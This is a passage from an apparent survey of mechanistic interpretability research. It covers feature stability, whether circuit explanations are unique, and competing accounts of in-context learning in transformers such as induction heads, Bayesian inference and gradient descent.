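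Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable features from one run lay mostly in a subspace that also fitted those from other runs. That subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions, so some overlap was to be expected. A controlled test on artificial data, built from 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane, made the explanation more plausible. The autoencoders recovered the independent features almost perfectly in every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows how instability can arise, though the researchers acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

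They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. Automatic descriptions of those features could still score highly, but almost no features were stable. So a convincing description is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned, and reappearance is better evidence. However, an autoencoder with more stable features can capture less of what is in the activations. In the older type of autoencoder, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but it captured 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active entries.

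### Comparing models without explaining each one

Finding and describing a circuit in every model would be slow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first describing that algorithm. It treats two explanations as equivalent if they fit exactly the same networks.

To apply it, they need many networks that share each model's algorithm. They make these by altering parts of the model that don't affect the behaviour, which should leave the explanation unchanged. The comparison of two models, A and B, then goes as follows:

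1. Make altered copies of A and B.
2. Measure how well a linear map can translate between the activations of A and those of its own altered copy.
3. Do the same for A and B, and note whether A is closer to its own copy or to B.
4. Repeat these comparisons starting from B, then run the whole procedure again with new copies.

If the algorithms are the same, A should be as close to B as to its own copies, and the copies should win about half the time. Let s be the number of wins for the copies in n rounds of two comparisons each. The score, called congruity, is

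1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the copies win 110 times in 100 rounds, the score is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9, which suggests a shared algorithm. If they win 190 times, the score is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on a task with known answers, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score can also reflect partial similarity.

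On the indirect-object task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. If Pythia-160M is equivalent to Pythia-2.8B on this task, researchers need to interpret only the smaller model. Despite the low average between families, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium were more alike than expected, as were Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small, and the researchers could not explain why.

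The method saves limited work because it requires knowing which parts can be altered safely. For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that other researchers had already located. A low score is also hard to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia had different training data, so their activations might be hard to translate into one another even if both models followed the same steps. The permutation test partly addresses this problem because its networks had varied architectures, but they were built to follow a given algorithm and had not learned one from text.

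### What has to recur

The evidence favours units of explanation more abstract than a particular neuron or head. The description "this head in layer 4 copies names" fit Pythia-160M for only part of its training, but the more general description "some heads copy the name that earlier heads have not marked as repeated" continued to fit. Hu and colleagues cite this result and the reproducible subspaces of sparse autoencoders as reasons to reconsider the unit of explanation.

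The shared indirect-object algorithm is still a description of parts and their connections, so it doesn't settle the question in favour of models of whole systems. Tigges and colleagues could test for it only by finding those parts again in each model. A catalogue of components remains useful if it lists the roles that components play. It saves less work than a list of fixed locations would, because researchers have to find which heads fill those roles in each new network.

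Exemplars have a different weakness, since a network that uses the Clock can represent others only if researchers can say which ones. Differences in width and attention are easy to describe and partly predict whether a network will use the Clock or the Pizza. But if the initial weights can also affect which algorithm a network learns, two networks with identical descriptions may use different algorithms, and studying one will not reveal which the other uses. A better exemplar would then be a family of solutions, such as the matrix algorithm together with the list of matrices a network might use. Zhong and colleagues similarly recommend mapping the conditions under which each algorithm appears.

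Drawing such a map requires many networks that differ in controlled ways, and few exist. Trott points out that developers build most models for research or commercial purposes and rarely release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints, so the available models are not a representative sample of the possible ones. He argues that automated tools for finding the circuits in each new model would not remove the need to generalise, because researchers would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, to make sense of the tools' findings.

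## Is there one correct way to divide a network into parts?

Two networks can do the same task in different ways, so their circuits may differ. A more troubling case is a single network with several circuits for one behaviour that all pass the usual tests, because researchers then can't say which is the mechanism. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for each parameter. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in a similar sense.

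### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations made of logic gates such as AND and OR.

They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates. A reading counts if the label of each neuron, 0 or 1, always follows from the labels of the neurons that feed it. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. They tried every group of neurons that might hold the intermediate values and kept the placements with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy.

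This one network had 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 readings each, or 45,543 in total. The second search found 159 perfect placements, including some for each algorithm.

An invented circuit shows how two readings can both fit. It has inputs a and b and two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b)

n₂ = ReLU(3a + 3b − 2)

output = 2n₁ − n₂

| Inputs | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
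| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

If n₁ counts as "on" from 1 upwards and n₂ only at 4, then n₁ is an OR gate, n₂ is an AND gate, and the output is "OR but not AND", which is XOR. But if n₁ counts as on only at 2, and n₂ from 1 upwards, then n₁ is the AND gate, n₂ is the OR gate, and the output is still XOR.

Here an interchange intervention decides between the two readings. Copying n₁ = 2 from the inputs 1 and 1 into a run on 0 and 1 gives an output of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, which counts as 1 if the cut-off is 0.5. If n₁ is the OR gate, its label was already 1, so the output should stay at 1, as it does. If n₁ is the AND gate, its label has changed from 0 to 1 and the output should be 0, so this reading fails. But the 159 placements had all passed tests of this type, so interchange interventions can rule out some explanations and still leave more than one.

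Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped being significant after four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which learn many tasks, may also have fewer explanations.

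The counts also include some explanations that differ only in unimportant ways. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. But such differences would not explain why two different algorithms both fitted the same network perfectly.

### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

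Nobody can list every circuit in a language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, instead searched GPT-2 for circuits that differ as much as possible. Their circuits consist of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, of which there are about 32,500. Each connection has an adjustable switch, and an optimiser sets the switches to minimise

task error + λ₁ × (connections used) + λ₂ × (success of the connections left out) + λ₃ × (connections reused from an earlier circuit).

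The last term pushes each new search away from what the previous ones found. A connection that is off contributes zero, not an average value, so each circuit has to do the task without any help from the rest of the model. (Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.)

Chen and colleagues found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289 for the indirect-object task. Both circuits gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this small overlap as close to chance, although it is roughly double the 46 or so connections that two random selections of these sizes would share. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, although the circuits' average accuracy was 99.6%. Pairs of circuits for other common test tasks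 overlapped by 5% to 11%, and each circuit was right at least 91% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also prove that such circuits should exist under mild assumptions. As an invented example, suppose six connections add 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to the logit difference, and a total of 1.5 is enough for a safe answer. The first and last connections together reach that total, as do the second and fifth, and the third and fourth. A large network has so many combinations of connections that some with little overlap must reach almost the same total. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small differences between totals don't change the answer.

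In this example, however, the network uses all six connections. Although several small sets of connections would each be enough on their own, there is only one correct answer to how much each connection adds. So having many small circuits does not make the network's computation indeterminate.

Chen and colleagues go further and say that the alternative circuits are already active when the model runs normally, but their evidence for this is weaker. When they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the second circuit needs the 96 connections it shares with the first, or other parts of the model interfere with it. In both cases, we can't infer much about what the second circuit does in the intact model from its success in isolation.

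The smallest circuit they found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a head in a late layer, and from that head to the output. It was right on 86.7% of prompts. Wang and colleagues classified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. Since the circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, it probably attends to all words equally, and so lowers the repeated name's score twice and the other name's once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method that the full model doesn't use, since in the full model the same head makes the right name less likely.

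Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They found good circuits that avoided all three only when they separated the prompts by the order of the names. Franco and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 small uses different signals for the two orders, so treating two behaviours as one may partly explain why the circuit isn't unique.

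### How the method affects the result

Some of the variation between circuits comes from choices researchers make before they start. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, goes through a model's connections and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed the order of heads within a layer, which is arbitrary. They got circuits with 353 connections on average when they replaced a deleted connection's signal with one from another prompt, and 2,195 when they replaced it with zero. A second algorithm gave different circuits when they changed only the names in the prompts.

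*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more direct conflict in pretrained language models. Setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

Patching has similar problems. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors for the important words, and the other replaces those words with similar ones. The two methods could identify different parts of the same model as important. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, because noise can put a network into states it never reaches on real text.

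They also found that measuring success by probability can hide parts that work against the right answer. Suppose the right name has a probability of 2% in the corrupted run (an invented figure). Patching a part that raises its logit by 1 increases the probability to 5.3%, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. Patching a part that lowers the logit by 1 reduces it to 0.7%, a loss of only 1.3 points. The logit difference changes by 1 in both cases, so by that measure the two parts are equally important.

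These results make it hard to interpret a faithfulness score without knowing how the researcher removed the rest of the network. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion, and examines what happens when someone files a circuit as evidence instead of just publishing it. Anyone relying on that evidence needs to know whether another reasonable method would have produced a different circuit.

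### Features made of other features

If networks had one canonical set of features, a good sparse-autoencoder dictionary would be complete (no features missing) and atomic (no entry is a combination of others). Leask and colleagues (2025) tested both properties in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

Researchers tested whether a smaller dictionary was complete by inserting entries from a larger one. Some improved the reconstruction, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others duplicated information already there and were useful only as replacements for existing entries.

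Leask and colleagues tested whether entries were atomic by training a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. Many entries were combinations, such as one for Einstein that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small dictionaries therefore leave things out, while large ones contain entries that researchers can divide further. They suggest choosing a size that suits the task, or looking for canonical units by another method.

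The Einstein result doesn't show that the network uses the three smaller features, because the second autoencoder favours sparse descriptions too. An intervention could provide better evidence. If activating the three smaller features together made a model talk about German scientists in general, while activating the combined direction made it talk about relativity, that would be a reason to count Einstein as a feature in its own right.

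### Stricter tests

One reply to all these results is that the tests are too easy. Chen and colleagues' own data partly support this. With a method called Edge Pruning, the least similar circuits overlapped by only 6.4% when they had to get the right name, but by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra agreement comes from connections that have little to do with the task. But a circuit that reproduces more of the model's behaviour is a better candidate for what the model does, so at least some of the agreement may be real.

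Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter use of causal abstraction, in which researchers must account for every state of the network and give a causal justification for anything they leave out. This would exclude circuits that work only because the rest of the model is switched off. However, an explanation simplifies less when it has to cover more of the network. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a proposal to test each explanation against several criteria at once.

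Circuits with different connections might also carry out the same function, in which case they are not competing explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports this for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. But *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore need to check in each case whether two circuits differ in function as well as structure.

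Another option is to report a quantity that has only one value even when the circuit is not unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) defines circuit size as the number of parts in the smallest set that carries a given variable, where a set qualifies if swapping its activations succeeds more often than a chosen threshold. Several sets might tie for smallest, but they would all have the same size. Measuring circuit size for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small involved testing all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. The measure can also distinguish networks that behave identically. Thirty small recurrent networks all learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, but at a threshold of 90%, ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a size of three and one had a size of four.

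*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of a group of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model was unsure of its answer, and less so when it was confident.

### The shortest description

Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation is enough to choose between equally faithful ones, because simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one extra node.

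Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, develop a more careful version of the idea. In their framework, an explanation describes each part of a network and how the parts fit together, and it must be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part does to within a chosen error. Among the explanations that meet this standard, the best is the shortest, measured in bits. They limit its length with the sum

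(bits to describe the parts and their wiring) + (bits to explain the parts to a person).

Dividing a network into simpler parts usually shortens the description of each part but lengthens the description of the wiring. It may also produce parts that are mathematically simple but hard for people to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a new division as an improvement only if it removes at least as many bits from the description of the network as it adds to the explanation of the parts. For example, a division that cuts the description from 1,000 bits to 700 and lengthens the explanation from 200 to 350 (invented figures) saves 150 bits overall.

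This approach could give a definite answer for the Einstein feature. Naming one entry in a dictionary of about 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so describing Einstein as a German, a scientist and a famous person takes about 30. A separate entry for Einstein would save about 20 bits each time he came up. If adding that entry took 10,000 bits, it would be worth adding if Einstein came up more than about 500 times.

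However, the answer depends on the data, because Einstein would be a feature in a collection of physics books but perhaps not in one of cookery books. It also depends on the reader, as Gauderis and colleagues accept, because the effort needed to explain a part varies with a person's goals and knowledge. They can readily automate only the other term. They hope that shorter descriptions will usually be easier to understand, but their proofs do not assume this. A shortest description is therefore a reasonable choice for a given purpose, but its brevity is not evidence that the network is organised that way.

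### Dividing the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives two reasons for dividing a network's weights instead of its activations. If training encodes mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them, and methods based on activations have not produced a standard way to split a model into reusable mechanisms.

The first such method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, divides a network's weights into components that meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, only a few of them should matter on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses very simple pieces. It writes each weight matrix as

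W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …,

where each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction to its output, u. A second network learns to predict how important each piece is on a given input. Training then removes unimportant pieces at random and penalises the decomposition if the output changes.

Different divisions of W can all have pieces that add up to W. Take a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. One division has a piece for copying each number. Another has a piece for each of the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and its pieces also add up to the whole matrix. On the input (1, 0), the first division needs only one piece, but the second needs both, because its pieces write (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first division is therefore sparser if the layer's inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), while the second is sparser if they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1).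 So the preferred division of the same weights depends on the data, as it does for a sparse autoencoder.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) extends this approach to a whole language model trained on natural text. Earlier studies mainly used toy models or decomposed only parts of a larger one. In addition to the random removals used before, the new method, VPD, searches for the removals that would damage the output most. A piece counts as unimportant only if the output holds up under these removals as well. VPD also adds a penalty that encourages simpler computations.

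The harder test is an advance because it is less likely to miss parts that a network relies on only in certain combinations. In GPT-2, each of Chen's three connections looked unimportant until the researchers removed two together. Parameter decomposition would provide stronger evidence for one correct division if separate runs on the same network produced the same pieces. Many sparse-autoencoder features do not reappear across runs in this way.

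### Explanations to find or to choose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, a claim they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. The explanation consists of the network's learned computations and the representations they work on. A researcher's account is faithful if its intermediate values closely match the network's activations at every layer, not merely if it produces the same output.

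They support this with a philosophical argument for scientific realism, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. Networks make accurate predictions about new data, so their representations probably correspond to something real. Similarly, if a researcher's account correctly predicts a network's activations layer by layer and the effects of interventions, it is probably close to the explanation inside the network.

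Ayonrinde and Jaburi also claim that this internal explanation is unique, but their argument would support two incompatible accounts if both predicted the activations equally well. Chen's circuits do not clearly refute the claim, though, because they leave out more than 95% of the model's connections, so their intermediate values probably differ greatly from the full model's. Méloux's placements are a more serious challenge because they matched the effects of interventions inside the network.

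Ayonrinde and Jaburi think there is one explanation to find, but that the best way to express it depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

A pragmatist would drop the claim about a unique internal explanation and keep only the second point. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this option with a dispute about distributed alignment search. Critics argued that swapping activations along the directions it finds can activate normally dormant pathways, which would misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still helped to predict and control the model. Both could be right, since an intervention may reliably change a behaviour without showing how the behaviour normally arises.

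Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept several explanations for a different reason. They think language models actually use several mechanisms for one task. They warn against what they call the localisation fallacy. If researchers find a reliable circuit for a task and later see the model do the task without it, they should not conclude that the model is guessing, because it may be using another reliable circuit.

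This warning is sound, but Queloz and Beckmann rely on Chen's circuits as their clearest evidence that separate circuits can do the same task. By their own standard, a mechanism supports trust only if the model uses it and it controls the output. Running a circuit with the rest of the model switched off tests neither condition. The Dallas example from Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence of parallel routes, because Lindsey and colleagues traced both on the same prompt.

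### Do exemplars avoid the problem?

Someone who uses one system as an exemplar claims only that other systems resemble it in certain respects. Rival explanations of the system are then less of a problem, because the claim can still be true if they all agree on those respects. For example, if the claim is only that a step occurs, it doesn't matter which neurons carry it out. Weisberg's multiple-models idealisation even allows for incompatible models.

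Exemplars have the clearest advantage when researchers build the parts into the model. Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their toy model, so nobody needs to ask whether those features are the right ones. But researchers who apply the model to a real network must decide what that network's features are. For example, the toy model predicts that rare features share neurons more. To use that prediction, a researcher must first decide whether Einstein is one rare feature or a combination of three more common ones.

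A small network that researchers train and then interpret has no such advantage. Méloux's networks are simpler than the ones Nanda and Adhikari studied, and small enough that their explanations could be listed, but they still had thousands. Nanda's account of modular addition has stronger support than a perfect score on XOR, since replacing parts of the network with exact formulas did not harm its performance. For most small networks, nobody has done a comparable test, and a researcher who generalises from one explanation without looking for others may be relying on an arbitrary choice.

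Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also makes it harder to defend idealised exemplars. They require a mechanistic explanation to refer only to real entities, and they cite the circuit-efficiency account of grokking as one that fails this requirement. They allow that idealised accounts can help with prediction or intuition, but on their view an idealised exemplar's misdescriptions would not count as part of the mechanism, even if no alternative explanation had passed the same tests.

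## Does what holds of a simplified model hold of a large one?

Even when a small network has one well-supported explanation, that explanation may not hold for large networks, because the simplification may have removed something that matters. An attention-only transformer has no MLP layers, and a network trained only on sums has not learned a language. Anyone who applies an explanation of such a network to a large one assumes that these differences don't change the mechanism. Researchers have tested this assumption for in-context learning, arithmetic, and simplified copies of the model they want to understand.

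### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known discovery from small transformers. Suppose that a story contains the name "Mrs Dursley" and later the word "Mrs" again. If each word is a single token, the copying works like this:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer writes into the residual stream that the word before was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Mrs". Its query matches the key at "Dursley", so it attends there.
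3. The induction head copies "Dursley" to the output, which raises that word's logit.

The rule works for any pair of words, but it can mislead. In a test on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Researchers at Anthropic had worked out this mechanism in attention-only models with two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked whether it accounts for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose from under 0.15 nats (units of loss) to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.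 An advantage of 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period.

Induction heads and in-context learning appear together, but they may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. A one-layer model can't form induction heads because it has no earlier head to carry out the first step. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes that step unnecessary. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, ablating the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

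Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlations and examples. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied repeated random tokens also matched words between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. They suggested that large models use a "fuzzy" version of induction, which finds something *similar* earlier in the text and copies what came next. The most serious alternative they named is that larger models have room for other mechanisms that combine heads from different layers, and that these might form at the same time as induction heads.

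### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, published the following year, described another candidate.

A function vector is the sum of several attention heads' average outputs over many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without examples can make the model give opposites anyway. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, some of these heads attended like induction heads on prompts with examples, but not on repeated random tokens.

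To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. If this raises the probability of "cold" as the opposite of "hot" from 5% to 12% (invented figures), the head's score is the increase, 0.07.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads will also remove some function-vector heads.

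Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top heads of the other type when ablating one type of head. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random heads, but ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally, so studying that model alone would not have revealed the difference.

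The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on prompts with examples but select induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by selecting heads on one set of tasks and testing them on another.

Their result also doesn't contradict that of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the difference in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The mistake was to assume that this measure and accuracy on tasks with examples reflect the same ability. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same difference between the two measures in three other models. Two of them, one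 that gained layers during training and one that reused its layers, relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did.

Large models still use induction heads for copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested how well models recall a list in order. After one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced the next with a probability of 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance level on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did badly but stayed above chance.

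Some heads seem to apply the same pattern to operations instead of words. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave models sums whose answers were one too high, such as "1+1=3", and the models answered new sums the same way. It traced this to heads that pass on "add one" much as an induction head passes on a word, and found signs of the same mechanism in Llama and Mistral models. This supports the idea of fuzzy induction, but only for one unusual task.

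The two types of head are also connected through training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, the small attention-only models were a good guide to large models early in training, but less so to fully trained ones.

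### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Other accounts describe the whole model as if it followed a procedure from statistics. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) treats the model as working out which hidden concept produced the prompt. The probability of an answer is then

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | prompt, concept) × p(concept | prompt),

added up over all the concepts.

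Suppose that a prompt lists countries and cities, and that the concept is either "capital" or "largest city", with starting probabilities of 30% and 70%. Suppose also that each example has a probability of 0.9 under a concept it fits and 0.1 under one it doesn't (all these figures are invented). "France: Paris" fits both concepts, so it changes nothing. "Turkey: Ankara" fits only "capital", whose probability rises to

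(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.79.

The example "Australia: Canberra" raises the probability that the prompt is about capitals to 0.97, so the model should complete "Canada" with "Ottawa" rather than "Toronto". The weights don't change, since the model has already learned both concepts, capital and largest city, and only has to infer which one applies.

The account mainly idealises the data. It assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which move between unseen states and produce a word from each, but real text is not generated this way. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the result also requires the concepts to be distinguishable, and that it is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

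Transformers trained on suitable artificial tasks behave like ideal Bayesian predictors. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained one on 12.8 million prompts. On 1,000 test prompts, the squared difference between its predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian predictor was below 0.01.

For pretrained language models, a more demanding test uses the martingale property. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian predictor can't expect its own prediction to move in a particular direction. Take a coin of unknown bias that has landed heads three times in four tosses. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6. It will rise to 5/7 after another head or fall to 4/7 after a tail, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is

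(4/6 × 5/7) + (2/6 × 4/7) = 4/6.

A predictor that would move to 0.8 after a head and 0.6 after a tail has an average next prediction of 0.73. If it were Bayesian, it would already predict 0.73, but it does not.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) applied this condition to language models. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), the models violated a property that any Bayesian predictor must have in such settings. It also warns that a low average loss is not enough to infer Bayesian behaviour. The exact account therefore fails for those models, but an approximate one could still be useful. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) uses inference over concepts to model the effects of giving a model examples and of adding a direction to its activations.

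### In-context learning as gradient descent

On the second statistical account, a transformer trains a small model inside itself while it reads the prompt. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error. In 2022, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a simplified attention layer can carry out one such step exactly.

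Suppose that the task is to learn a rule of the form y = Wx from N examples, starting from W = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

W = (η/N) × (y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + y_N x_N),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The prediction for a new input x is then

Wx = (η/N) × (y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + y_N(x_N · x)).

An attention head can compute this sum if its keys are the example inputs, its query is the new input and its values are the example answers. The head then weights each answer in proportion to how well its input matches the new one.

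With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a learning rate of 0.4 and a new input of 3, gradient descent gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 2 × 3 = 6. The head scores the two answers 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and also predicts 0.2 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 6.

The match is exact only for linear attention, which uses the scores as they are. An ordinary transformer first turns them into probabilities with softmax, so the head would output a weighted average of 2 and 4, about 3.9 here, and could not reach 6 by itself.

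Von Oswald's team also trained linear attention layers on random problems of this type, with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. A trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Blending its weights with the hand-built ones left the loss unchanged. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) analyses the same single-layer case theoretically. So in this setting, the account describes what training produces as well as what is possible. Von Oswald's team hypothesised that language models learn from their prompts by similar mechanisms, but expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

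### Testing gradient descent on LLaMa

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the evidence supports a weaker claim than people took from it. It shows that *some* weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but not that training on ordinary text produces such weights. The transformers in the earlier experiments had trained only on sequences of example problems, the same kind of task the researchers then tested them on.

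The hand-built weights are also much sparser than real ones. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, over 99.99% of the key and query weights would have to be zero, but the real proportion near zero is much lower. The construction also divides by the number of examples, with no account of how a model would adjust to prompts of different lengths.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether the order of examples affects LLaMa-7B's predictions. Order makes no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which averages over the examples. When the researchers put the same eight examples in ten different orders, LLaMa-7B's predictions changed considerably, and more than they did under variants of gradient descent that process examples in sequence. If the examples are exchangeable, this sensitivity is also a problem for an exact Bayesian account.

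The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt, and compared the ten most probable next tokens from each method. The fine-tuned and prompted models shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, while prompting reached 69% with far fewer. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompted model may recognise the task and use what it has already learned, which is closer to the Bayesian account.

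These results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the model, but weaker evidence against a small model hidden inside the network. Shen and colleagues couldn't search exhaustively for a hidden model, so they fine-tuned the value weights of a single middle or late layer instead. They also made 200 passes over the examples, whereas von Oswald's account involves about one step per layer. But the sensitivity to the order of the examples counts against any exact version in which the hidden model learns from all of them at once.

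Even among small transformers trained on regression, the best explanation may depend on the model's size. Shen and colleagues cite work by Akyürek and colleagues in which smaller models resembled gradient descent and larger ones resembled least squares, a method that finds the best-fitting line directly. Von Oswald's team thought that larger models still used gradient descent but transformed the data first.

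### From modular addition to language models

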